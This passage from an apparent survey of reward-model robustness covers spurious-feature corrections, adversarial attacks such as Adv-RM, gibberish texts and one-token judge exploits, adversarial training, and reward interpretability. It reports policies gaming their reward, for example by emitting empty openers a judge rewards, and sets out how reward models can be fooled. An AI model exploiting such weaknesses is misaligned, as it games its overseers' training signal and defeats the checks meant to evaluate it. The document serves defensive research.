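| DeBERTa | 83.7% → 46.6% | 9.4 → −3.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 67.5% → 75.9% | 30.6 → −1.5 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 71.0% → 81.4% | 23.1 → 1.8 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 56.2% → 75.5% | 22.6 → 0.5 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 67.7% → 69.8% | 27.1 → 0.8 points |

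The drop in DeBERTa's accuracy is a success, because the lost accuracy came only from length. After the correction, Skywork-Llama-8B also scored hedged answers more sensibly on MMLU, rating the direct version higher 65% of the time when it could identify the correct answer but only 34% of the time when it couldn't. Order bias fell for some models and barely changed for others.

The best strength for the correction varies by model. In a related test, the researchers added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to each correct answer. They then measured the correlation between the confidence level the reward model scored highest and whether it could answer the question. At full strength, the correction raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. At half strength, it did not lower the correlation for Skywork-Llama-8B.

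When Fein and colleagues removed length, order and hedging together, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. They report that the corrected models are no more than 5 points worse than the originals, but 5 points is also the gap between the first and fifth models in the ranking. In best-of-64 sampling on mathematics problems, removing the length direction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of this gain came from DeBERTa, and the four newer models changed by at most 0.2 points.

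The same correction did not work for sycophancy. On the mixed reasoning tasks, it reduced Skywork-Qwen-8B's agreement with wrong users from 36.5% to 16.0%. But when the user was right and the reward model would otherwise have been wrong, agreement also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. The network seems to represent both kinds of agreement similarly. When a linear classifier was used to distinguish them from the network's activations, its accuracy ranged from chance to moderate, depending on the model. Fein and colleagues expect style to be hard to correct with this method too, because it is mixed with content and varies with the prompt.

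### When a correction creates another bias

Spurious features also correlate with one another, so removing one can increase the policy's use of another. Lamparth and colleagues demonstrated this by training a small Llama model with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. They subtracted a penalty proportional to the number of tokens and ran four training runs at each of three penalty strengths. The table compares no penalty with the strongest one:

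| | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the change. A likely reason is that hedging takes words, so shorter answers tend to be more confident. Multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same, so someone monitoring only that and length would have considered the penalty a success.

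Length is also linked to sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers to people who had described a personal conflict in which other readers judged them to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. A length penalty might therefore favour sycophancy, although sycophancy didn't change significantly in their training experiment.

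They also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or removes too much. The proof changes only the reference policy and keeps the reward model, the correction, the test data and the true reward fixed. Every test score stays the same, but the trained policy improves in one case and gets worse in another. None of the 30 published methods they surveyed, including mechanistic reward shaping, came with enough evidence to rule out a shifted bias. To rule it out, one would have to measure confidence, sycophancy and other features in the answers of the policy trained on the corrected reward.

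### New kinds of questions

Predicting how a reward model generalises was already difficult in 2023. *Generalization Analogies* (2023), which introduced the GENIES benchmark, trained reward models on one kind of data and tested them on another, across 69 distribution shifts. No training method consistently beat the others. On the sycophancy shift, ordinary fine-tuning scored −0.10 on the benchmark's measure of generalisation, while a method that reads a direction in the network's activations scored 0.41. On the shift from easy to hard programming tasks, fine-tuning did better, scoring −0.06 against −0.24. When training used short answers and testing used long ones, fine-tuning scored 0.00 and a random baseline scored 0.52. The models are now old, but the mixed results fit Fein and colleagues' finding that a method that works for one bias can fail for another.

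The way a model computes the reward also affects how it generalises. An explicit reward model has a final layer that outputs a score. But any language model $\pi$ trained from a reference model also defines an implicit reward:

$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compare implicit and explicit reward models in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*. Implicit reward models tend to generalise worse, especially to new kinds of data, even when both types share the same training data, loss and starting network. Using theory and experiments, Razin and colleagues conclude that this is because implicit reward models rely more heavily on superficial cues in individual tokens, and they give evidence against several other explanations.

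The formula helps explain the result. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the implicit reward is a sum with one term per token. Training makes a preferred answer more likely by raising the probability of its particular words, and a paraphrase that uses other words may gain little. An explicit reward model scores the network's internal representation of the answer, which can be similar for an answer and its paraphrase. Explicit reward models can still rely on superficial cues, as the biases of the five models above show.

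### Changing the training data

Causal data augmentation is the main alternative to correcting a finished reward model. It adds training comparisons in which the spurious features no longer predict the label. Liu and colleagues do this without listing those features. They assume that real quality depends on how well an answer fits its prompt, and define an artifact as anything that affects preferences but depends only on the answers. They then combine prompts with answers to other prompts and label the new comparisons by three rules:

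- If both answers belong to the prompt, keep the original label.
- If only one belongs to the prompt, prefer that one.
- If neither belongs to the prompt, call it a tie.

A long, bulleted answer now loses to a short, plain one whenever the long one answers a different question. The researchers dropped many of the comparisons that the first reward model already handled well, which left 2.4 million examples. Accuracy on the original RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. It rose from 51.5% to 65.6% on difficult chat questions but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. Policies trained on the new reward wrote answers averaging 1,723 characters, down from 2,416.

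Liu and colleagues also planted an artifact by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred answers in the training data. They then added the phrase to some of a policy's answers and had each reward model choose the best of 8 or 64. If 5% of the answers contain the phrase and a reward model always prefers answers with it, the chosen answer contains the phrase 34% of the time with 8 candidates and 96% of the time with 64. The reward model trained on augmented data was less affected by the phrase than the ordinary one.

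Liu and colleagues claim that training on the augmented data entirely removes the causal effect of artifacts, but the three rules don't guarantee this. A reward model could give 0 to every irrelevant answer and 1 plus a bonus for length to every relevant one. It would satisfy the last two rules and still score longer relevant answers higher. The shorter answers in their experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the proof. Their definition of an artifact also excludes sycophancy, because whether an answer agrees with the user depends on the prompt.

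*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) adds pairs of answers that differ mainly in one causal attribute, a feature that should matter to an answer's quality. A language model identifies these attributes and writes the pairs. Its edits can accidentally change spurious features too, so the method also puts pairs of answers under an irrelevant question and labels them ties. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) contrasts this approach, which strengthens the effect of causal attributes, with Liu and colleagues' approach, which weakens the effect of spurious ones. Its own causal graph adds the intention behind the prompt, so an artifact must also be independent of that intention.

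These remedies differ mainly in what they assume about spurious features:

| Remedy | What it assumes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Length penalty | Someone knows that length is spurious and how much to subtract | Features that correlate with length, such as confidence |
| Mechanistic reward shaping | Someone can name the feature and supply examples with and without it | Biases mixed with useful information, such as sycophancy |
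| Answers from other prompts | Spurious features don't depend on the prompt | Agreement with the user, and bonuses that apply only to relevant answers |
| Causal rubrics | A language model can identify what makes an answer good | Attributes that the language model gets wrong or leaves out |

For a known bias with a clear test, mechanistic reward shaping requires few resources and is easy to check. Augmentation is more promising for features nobody has listed, but it requires training a new reward model.

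### Features that people really want

Many of these features are arguably not spurious. People often want a detailed answer, clear formatting or a confident tone, and it is correct to agree with a user who is right. The failed correction for sycophancy supports this view, since it removed helpful agreement along with the harmful kind. The overcorrection for length in the newer reward models also supports it.

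However, the objection doesn't excuse most of the errors that Fein and colleagues measured. Their standard allows a reward model to take length into account, as long as extra words alone don't make it rank a wrong answer above a correct one. Few people who ask a mathematics question would want a wrong answer because it was longer. Sensitivity to the order of the options can't reflect a real preference either.

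A real preference for longer answers also doesn't imply that longer is always better. As in the earlier example of the padded answer, the labels can be right about the answers people compared, and the mistake is to extend the pattern beyond those answers. Gao and colleagues report that in other experiments, optimised policies wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been preferred.

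For open-ended questions, it is harder to say how much a feature should count. Liu and colleagues compared their method with ODIN, which splits the reward into a part for quality and a part for length. In an automatic evaluation, the policy trained with ODIN won 37.1% of comparisons, and the policy trained on the ordinary reward won 41.1%. When the evaluation adjusted for length, ODIN's policy won 48.3% and the ordinary policy 33.5%. Which of these two policies is better depends on whether users value the extra length, which neither win rate measures. The policy trained with Liu and colleagues' augmented data beat both, winning 43.3% before the adjustment and 52.5% after it, so in this case shorter answers did not mean a lower win rate.

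## Adversarial inputs to reward models

A reward model's bonus for longer answers comes from a pattern in its training data, so anyone who suspects the bonus can measure it on ordinary answers. An adversarial input need not match any such pattern. A search for such inputs keeps the one with the most extreme score, which may be so unlike the training data that no label constrained its score.

Rebalancing the training data can weaken a spurious correlation, but many adversarial inputs don't rely on a correlation in the data. The two categories overlap, since a search for high-scoring inputs will also exploit a reward model's preference for longer responses if that is the quickest way to raise the score.

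### Ways to search

Searches differ in what they need from the reward model and in what they can produce:

| Search | Access needed | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search on images or states | Weights of the reward model | Any image or state, unless another term keeps it realistic |
| Gradient-guided token swaps | Weights of the reward model | Any string of tokens, often unreadable |
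| Repeated small edits | Scores only | Variants of an existing answer |
| Language model trained to attack | Scores only | Fluent text, or any text if something scrambles its output |
| Policy in ordinary reinforcement learning | Scores only | Whatever training can reach from the starting policy |

Gradients work best for finding adversarial images and states because these can change by tiny amounts, and the gradient gives the direction that raises the score. Text changes one whole token at a time, so the gradient can only be used to pick candidate replacements, which then have to be tested.

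Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, used gradient search to find errors before an agent could exploit them. Their method, ReQueST, first learns from random behaviour how the environment works. It then searches for an imagined trajectory $\tau$ that maximises

$$J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau)$$

where $p(\tau)$ is the trajectory's probability under the learned model of the environment. $J$ takes four forms in turn: a high predicted reward, a low predicted reward, disagreement among several reward models, and difference from the trajectories that already have labels. A user labels the results, and the reward model learns from the new labels. If $\lambda$ is zero, the trajectories can be incomprehensible to the user. If it is too large, the search finds only ordinary behaviour.

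Reddy and colleagues searched for low-scoring states mainly to collect examples of unsafe ones. The same search could find good states that the model underrates and the agent therefore avoids.

In a navigation task, ReQueST's reward model detected every unsafe state, and the agent never entered one. With earlier methods, the reward model detected none of them and the agent failed 75% of the time. A program simulated the user, so the experiment doesn't show how reliably people can label hypothetical behaviour.

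### A language model trained to attack

For text, one can train a second language model to write answers that the reward model overrates. Simply rewarding it for high scores isn't enough, because it may learn to write good answers. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, therefore used a second reward model as a check. Their method, Adv-RM, rewards an answer by

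$$R_1-\lambda R_2$$

provided that its score $R_1$ under the target model is above the average for ordinary answers to that prompt. $R_2$ is its score under the other model, and $\lambda$ is usually greater than 1. With $\lambda=10$, an answer that scores 3 under both models earns −27, while one that scores 1 under the target and −1 under the other earns 11. The attack model therefore learns to write answers that only the target rates highly.

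Bukharin and colleagues attacked three reward models that did well on the RewardBench ranking. An attack succeeded if the target scored the attack answer above an ordinary one and human judges preferred the ordinary one:

| Target | Synonym substitution | Ordinary training continued too long | Adv-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma 27B | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 13% | 24% | 83% |
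| Nemotron-4 340B | 18% | 18% | 79% |

Each model had a different weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, the 70B model to long answers with nonsense in the middle, and the 340B model to answers without punctuation. The judges rated only 50 pairs per method, but the gaps are too large for the small sample to matter much.

Replacing the human judges with a language model can hide the problem. When Llama 405B judged the attacks on the 70B model, the success rate was 24%, compared with 83% when humans judged them. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that adversarial answers may fool the judge too.

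### When the policy finds the attack

A policy can also discover an attack during ordinary training. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a language model judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared the policy's answers with reference solutions and rewarded those it judged to match. The policy degenerated into writing only short openers, such as "Solution" or a promise to solve the problem step by step. The judge consistently rewarded these answers even though they contained no reasoning.

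The judge could be fooled even when it had the correct solution to compare against. Symbols that aren't words could also earn a reward. Fine-tuning smaller judges on data that included such empty answers made them much harder to fool this way.

### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a reward model would give high scores to text that any reader would recognise as meaningless. Their main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 ranking.

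The attack model was a language model that was trained by reinforcement learning, with the target reward model's score as its only reward. Before the target scored an answer, a fixed substitution replaced the answer's tokens with others, which turned fluent writing into nonsense. The attack model could then learn which of its own words produced high-scoring nonsense. It needed no access to the target's weights and no second reward model.

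Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on 100 prompts that covered factual questions, creative writing and matters of opinion, with eight answers per prompt. They compared each answer's score with that of a GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. They also scored random strings of tokens and repeated the experiment on a related reward model built on Qwen:

| Text | Llama-based model: mean score | Above GPT-5 | Qwen-based model: mean score | Above GPT-5 |
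|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | +17.48 | | +8.12 | |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Gibberish, first substitution | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Gibberish, second substitution | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

The low scores for random tokens show that the reward models don't overrate unfamiliar text in general. The attack model needed training to find the exceptions. Before training, its answers with the second substitution received an average score of −18.15 from the Llama-based model, and only about 1% of them scored higher than GPT-5's.

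The successful texts mix repeated fragments, code and words from several languages. One such text scored +43.75 as a response to a request for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, while GPT-5's story scored +30.63.

Zhang and colleagues also truncated some of the gibberish. With the first substitution, the average score was about +7 after 1,792 tokens but above +30 after the full 2,048. They conclude that the high score depends on length. But truncation also removes the ending, and standard reward models compute the score at the final token, so the last few hundred tokens may matter more than the total length. This test can't separate the two explanations.

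### Would ordinary training reach gibberish?

The substitution gave Zhang and colleagues' attack model one advantage over a policy in ordinary training. It turned every answer into gibberish from the start, so training could compare different pieces of gibberish and reinforce the better ones. An ordinary policy starts from fluent text and can reinforce only what it samples, and it will almost never sample hundreds of tokens of nonsense. Drifting gradually towards gibberish probably wouldn't help either, because random gibberish scores far below a fluent answer.

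The other advantage was that training included no KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues give an example of how such a penalty can discourage adversarial outputs. They used gradient-guided token swaps to attack Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, and calculated the effect of a policy that writes the best string they found 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. The string is so improbable under the reference policy that this adds 13.35 to the KL divergence but raises the average reward by less than 0.03. With the same divergence, a policy could write only the highest-scoring 1.6 in a million of the reference policy's answers, which would raise the reward far more.

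Zhang and colleagues' gibberish has a much larger advantage in score, so a penalty might not be enough to exclude it. Under the formula for the optimal policy with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, a gibberish text becomes more likely than the ordinary answers roughly when

$$\frac{r_{\text{gibberish}}-r_{\text{ordinary}}}{\beta}>-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{gibberish})$$

The gap in scores is about 26 if ordinary answers score as well as GPT-5's. Kwa and colleagues' string had a log-probability of about −10 per token. At that rate, 2,048 tokens of gibberish have a log-probability of about −20,000, so $\beta$ would have to be below roughly 0.0013 for gibberish to be the optimum. The true threshold could be higher, because much of the gibberish is repetitive and language models predict repetition fairly well. A weak penalty might therefore leave gibberish as the theoretical optimum, and the main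 obstacle to learning it would be that the policy never samples it.

The experiments fit this explanation. In a setup with a known gold reward, Bukharin and colleagues trained an ordinary policy for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. Only 1.3% of its answers to new prompts scored above average under the reward model but extremely low under the gold reward, compared with 100% for Adv-RM. The overtrained policy mostly wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting.

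Ordinary training finds adversarial inputs that are close to what the policy already writes. A policy that solves problems step by step already begins many answers with an opening phrase, so it only has to learn to stop after that phrase to produce an adversarial input. Gibberish is much further from what a policy writes, so the gibberish study is strong evidence that a leading reward model has large errors but gives little reason to expect ordinary training to exploit them. Those errors matter more directly if someone can submit arbitrary text to the reward model, for example when a developer uses it to select training data.

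### Good answers with low scores

The attacks on language reward models so far all look for overrated text. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, also search for good answers that the model underrates. Their method, REFORM, works as follows:

1. Take a language model that reliably gives good answers, and have it propose several likely next tokens at each step.
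2. Choose a token that lowers the reward model's score but is still fairly probable. The finished answer should be good but have a low score.
3. Do the reverse with a language model trained on flipped preferences, choosing tokens that raise the score of a bad answer.
4. Keep a new good answer if it scores below the original bad one, and a new bad answer if it scores above the original good one.
5. Add the correctly labelled pairs to the training data and train a new reward model.

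They applied this only to the 5% of training pairs that the reward model already ranked most confidently, because earlier work suggested that such pairs strongly influence what it learns.

REFORM had the clearest advantage in finding underrated good answers. Random edits and a method that prompts a language model to change chosen attributes both found overrated bad answers but mostly failed to find underrated good ones. Neither method uses the reward model's scores to guide the search.

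Pathmanathan and Huang tested the retrained models on two datasets about helpful and harmless answers. They made the test answers wordier, put harmful words in capitals, repeated harmful phrases, or misspelled harmful words. On average, REFORM lost less accuracy than ordinary reward models, although it did slightly worse with capitals. It also did better on average than Liu and colleagues' method of pairing prompts with answers to other prompts. REFORM enlarged the training set by 10%, while theirs made it eight times as large.

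Accuracy on unchanged test pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. With 512 test pairs per dataset, the drops amount to three and nine pairs. The labels are a larger concern because the method assumes that an answer from the good model is still good after the search has steered it towards a low score. Pathmanathan and Huang checked this assumption with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4, and they suggest that human labels could improve the data. They don't claim that the method makes a reward model robust in general, since no search can generate every failure.

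### Changes that should not matter

Some errors are common enough to find without a search. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 fixed changes to the RewardBench test. Some preserve the meaning, such as paraphrasing or adding spaces around punctuation. Others, such as typos, affect both answers equally and so shouldn't change which is better. All ten reward models lost accuracy, and some changes pushed it below chance.

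In the mathematics questions, every correct solution had its final answer in a box, and every incorrect one had it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. The formatting was a spurious feature of the benchmark, and part of the model's original accuracy came from it. Among the seven reward models that output a score directly, the one with the highest original accuracy lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes.

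Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give similar scores to an answer $y$ and its paraphrase $\tilde y$. If $s$ is the human score, the loss for each example is

$$(r(x,y)-s)^2+\alpha\,(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y))^2$$

The second term penalises any difference between the two scores. The table compares this model with one trained without that term:

| Part of the test | Original accuracy, ordinary → new | Accuracy after changes, ordinary → new |
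|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 90.5% | 78.3% → 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 66.4% | 54.1% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 78.9% | 75.3% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 84.9% | 65.9% → 69.1% |

Wu and colleagues report that the loss of accuracy on difficult chat fell by about half, from 16.6 to 8.7 points. More than half of that improvement comes from the new model's lower accuracy on the original questions. But its accuracy on the changed questions rose in three of the four parts, even though it had trained only on paraphrases. A language model judge also preferred the new model's results in up to 59% of cases when each reward model selected the best of 64 answers or supplied such answers for further training.

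### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds successful attacks, correctly labeled, to the training data. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs, each with the attack answer marked as rejected and an ordinary answer as preferred. People didn't need to label these pairs because the attack almost always succeeded. They trained a new reward model from scratch, attacked it, and repeated the process. After two rounds, Adv-RM could no longer find successful attacks.

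Policies trained on the resulting reward model kept improving on the starting policy for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary reward models. Their best quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit is that developers have more room for error in deciding when to stop training. Adding more than about 1,000 attack answers made results worse, perhaps because the answers were too similar. The procedure took three times as much computation, 672 GPU-hours instead of 224.

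Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, compared several kinds of adversarial training. They studied reward models together with two kinds of model that rank search results, since all of them give a text a score and fail when a bad text outscores a good one. They used four attacks on reward models:

- Simple edits, such as deleting letters or swapping words.
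- Token swaps guided by the reward model's gradient.
- Fluent swaps, in which another language model suggests words that fit the context.
- Inserting an unrelated sentence into a good answer.

The first three attacks edit a rejected answer for up to 512 steps and succeed if the edited answer outscores the preferred one. The fourth attack succeeds if its insertion raises the score at all.

For edits and insertions, training adds a penalty whenever the altered text $\tilde y$ scores higher than the original $y$:

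$$\max\big(0,\;r(x,\tilde y)-r(x,y)\big)^2$$

If the scores are 2.5 and 2, the penalty is 0.25. If the altered text scores lower, the penalty is zero, so this method does nothing for good answers that a harmless edit causes the model to underrate. Tamber and colleagues also tried small changes to the vectors that represent the tokens, training on paraphrases, and a combination of everything except paraphrases. The table gives attack success rates for a reward model with 3 billion parameters at medium training strength:

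| Adversarial training | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Fluent swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Simple edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Changes to token vectors | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 2.23% |
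| Combination | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

Most edit attacks still succeed even against the combination, but they take more steps. Simple edits took an average of 276 steps instead of 98, and fluent swaps took 83 instead of 49. Nobody checked whether the edited answers were still worse than the preferred ones, and dozens of sensible word changes might improve a bad answer, so the figures for fluent swaps may overstate the problem. The combination reduced average ordinary accuracy on two benchmarks only slightly, from 63.3% to 62.9%.

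Tamber and colleagues then trained language models with 3 and 8 billion parameters against these reward models. Policies moved furthest from the reference policy with the ordinary reward model, less far with medium-strength adversarial training, and least with high strength. A smaller divergence could simply mean that a policy has learned less, so its answers matter too. Gemini 3 Flash compared the 8-billion-parameter policies with those trained on the ordinary reward model:

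| Adversarial training | KL penalty weight | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 0.01 | 46.3% | 11.1% | 42.6% |
| Medium | 0.02 | 46.1% | 14.0% | 39.9% |
| High | 0.01 | 46.5% | 11.0% | 42.5% |
| High | 0.02 | 45.8% | 15.3% | 38.9% |

All four advantages are statistically significant but small. The policies gave better answers despite changing less, which suggests that they exploited fewer errors in the reward model. The evidence is indirect, though, because the judge is also a language model and may share some of the reward model's biases.

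Tamber and colleagues found no significant difference between medium and high strengths of adversarial training when they compared them directly. Medium won 45.6% to 43.4% with the lower penalty weight, and high won 43.2% to 42.1% with the higher one. Surprisingly, the high-strength reward model produced better policies than the one without adversarial training, even though it fitted ordinary held-out comparisons worse, which suggests that robustness can make up for a small loss of fit.

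### Whether robustness carries over

Training against one kind of edit can help against others. In the table above, training on gradient-guided swaps lowered the success of simple edits by about 20 points but hardly changed the success of inserted sentences. Training on inserted sentences helped somewhat against edits used to attack reward models, but it made such attacks slightly more successful on one of the search-ranking models.

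Wu and colleagues found that training on paraphrases also protected against very different changes, but Tamber and colleagues found little benefit against any attack. The results probably differ because Wu and colleagues chose their changes in advance and usually applied them to both answers, while Tamber and colleagues tried hundreds of edits to the worse answer and kept those that raised its score. Even if a reward model is stable under most changes, a few may raise the score sharply, and a search can find them.

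Larger and more accurate reward models aren't reliably harder to fool. When Tamber and colleagues attacked Skywork reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust, and attacks that inserted sentences worked better as the models grew.

The attacks also transfer poorly between reward models. Bukharin and colleagues found only weak transfer between the Skywork model and the others, and none between the two Nemotron models. Known adversarial answers are therefore a poor test of a new reward model, and testing it requires a search for answers that fool that particular model.

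A failed search for adversarial inputs is also limited evidence that a model is robust. Tamber and colleagues found that adversarial training of one search-ranking model seemed far more effective when the attack tried fewer edits. Bukharin and colleagues' attack stopped working after two rounds of training, but a different search might still succeed. Zhang and colleagues leave to future work whether adversarial training can protect a reward model against gibberish.

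## Looking inside reward networks

A search that finds no adversarial inputs does not show what the reward model computes. Researchers can also examine the network itself to find out which features raise or lower the score. They can do this without the true reward and before anyone trains a policy.

### Why a reward may be easier to understand than a policy

Michaud and colleagues argue that objectives are often simpler than the means of achieving them. They borrow an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, in which a friend drives a visitor to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor can't predict the turns but knows where the car will end up. Michaud and colleagues expect this gap to widen, because the policies of more capable agents will become harder to follow while human objectives, though complicated, should stay about as complex as they are now.

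Inspecting the reward directly also avoids the problem that a trained agent's bad behaviour may come from the training algorithm rather than the reward.

The argument is about the objective people have in mind, though, and a learned reward may be much messier. A reward model for language is a network with billions of parameters. Nadaf (2026) still gives reasons in *reward-lens* why one should be easier to study than an ordinary language model. A reward model outputs one number instead of a probability for each of some 50,000 tokens, and its final layer fixes which direction in the network's internal activity counts as better. Preference data also provide ready-made pairs of inputs to compare.

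### Saliency, occlusion and counterfactual inputs

Michaud and colleagues adapted three methods from research on image classifiers and game-playing policies.

Gradient saliency computes the derivative of the reward with respect to each number in the input, $\partial R/\partial(s,a,s')$. A large derivative at a pixel means that a slight change in its brightness changes the reward a lot. But the derivative only measures the effect of slight changes. If the reward is 1 when a pixel's brightness exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise, the derivative is zero at every brightness except 0.5, even though that pixel alone determines the reward.

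An occlusion map shows the effect of larger changes. The experimenter blurs one region of the image, records how much the reward changes, and repeats this for every region. Blurring removes information about exactly where an object is and, if the input contains several frames, how it is moving.

A counterfactual input is one that the experimenter edits by hand to test a hypothesis about what the network computes. Making such inputs takes time, so Michaud and colleagues used the two kinds of map to form hypotheses, then tested them with counterfactual inputs.

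Gradients work best when each input number has its own meaning, as in a small grid where one pixel is one square. In a large image, an object covers a block of pixels, and the reward may hardly depend on any single pixel, so an occlusion map is easier to interpret. Michaud and colleagues also tried four more elaborate methods (integrated gradients, Guided Grad-CAM, DeepLift and Shapley values), but they performed poorly.

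### The missing goal block

In one version of the navigation task, the goal appears at random in the top left or bottom right corner. The true reward depends on both images of a transition, but the gradient of the learned reward was far larger for the new image than for the old one. This suggested the rule described earlier, which gives a reward of 1 whenever no goal block is visible. Michaud and colleagues tested it with three handmade transitions:

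| Transition | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| No goal block anywhere | 0 | about 1 |
| Two goal blocks, agent has just reached one | 1 | about 0 |
| Many goal blocks, agent has just reached one | 1 | large negative value |

The third result suggests that the network does something closer to counting visible blocks, lowering the reward for each one. This would explain why policies trained on the learned reward also succeeded in a grid with two goals. In that grid, the network gave a reward of about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative rewards otherwise, so covering a block still raised the reward.

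The rule would fail in other grids. Michaud and colleagues imagine a grid with an object that removes all the goal blocks when the agent touches it. An agent maximizing the learned reward would go to that object and earn a true return of 0.

### The score on the screen

Michaud and colleagues used occlusion maps for Atari games. In Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks, the reward model was most sensitive to the ball's position, which makes sense because a ball far from the bricks can't score. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the score display was the most consistently salient region.

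Seaquest and Breakout both show a score, but they update it at different times. Seaquest updates the score in the same frame that brings the reward, so the network can predict the reward just by detecting that some pixels changed, without recognising the digits. Breakout updates it one time step later, when the change no longer helps to predict the reward.

To test this explanation, the researchers removed the display from the images. The Breakout model's output stayed the same, while the Seaquest model's became much noisier. They recommend removing score displays from Atari games before testing reward learning, since real tasks have no such display. They then trained policies for 10 million steps, always with reward models fitted to images that included the score:

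| Game | True return, trained on true reward | True return, trained on learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score displayed | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest, score displayed | 1,746 | 712 |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934 | 540 |

The table poses a puzzle. Removing the display took away the Seaquest model's main feature, but a policy trained on the noisy reward still got 58% of the return of a policy trained on the true reward, compared with 41% when the display was present. The Breakout model relied on the ball, as it should, and its policies got only 39% and 35%. The maps had correctly predicted which model's output would change, but not which model would train a better policy. (Each number is a single result with no measure of spread, so the exact percentages don't mean much.)

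Michaud and colleagues attribute this to the methods treating every change in output as equally important. As the earlier rescaling examples showed, a very large change in a reward can leave the best policy the same. Swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states can be a tiny change but still alter what the agent does. Saliency maps therefore flag serious errors along with many harmless differences. They can also miss errors, and Michaud and colleagues warn that their methods could give a false sense of security.

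### Searching for the simplest equivalent reward

Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, remove some of the harmless differences before anyone looks at the reward. Potential shaping never changes how a reward ranks policies, so one can search through all the shaped versions of a learned reward $r$ for the one that is easiest to understand:

$$\min_{\Phi}\; J(r+F_{\Phi})$$

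Here $F_{\Phi}$ is the shaping term from the potential $\Phi$, which is a small neural network or, in a grid, a table with one number per square. $J$ is a loss that is low for simple rewards. Jenner and Gleave used either the average absolute value of the shaped reward, which favours rewards that are zero almost everywhere, or the average change in reward from one time step to the next, which favours smooth curves. Gradient descent adjusts only the potential, so the method works with any reward model that can score a transition.

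The potential in the earlier shaping bonus is minus the number of steps to the goal. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a true reward of 1 at the goal, an agent that walks straight there from five steps away receives rewards of 1.4, 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 2. It is hard to tell from these numbers what the reward is for. Shaping with the opposite potential leaves 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the average size falls from 1.4 to 0.2. The search for a potential also has to consider transitions off this route, because on any single route some potential makes every reward zero, which would leave nothing to see in a plot.

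The method could also handle the harmless change in the two-goal grid. A constant potential adds the same amount to every reward. If episodes don't end at the goal, the search can therefore use one to raise the slightly negative rewards to zero and leave a positive reward only for reaching a goal.

Jenner and Gleave first tested the search in a 10-by-10 grid, on rewards they had shaped themselves. One original reward was 1 at a goal square, and another also favoured a diagonal path to the goal. They shaped each with three potentials, including a random one, and the search recovered something close to the original every time.

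The search worked less well on learned rewards. Rewards learned from preferences still looked very noisy afterward, although the goal was somewhat easier to see. Rewards that an adversarial method learned from demonstrations were even further from the true reward. The researchers also plotted learned rewards over five expert episodes of the mountain car task, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The search made the curves much simpler but left some noise. For shaped copies of the true reward in the same task, it produced simple curves without noise, so the noise in the learned rewards is probably real error that the search exposed.

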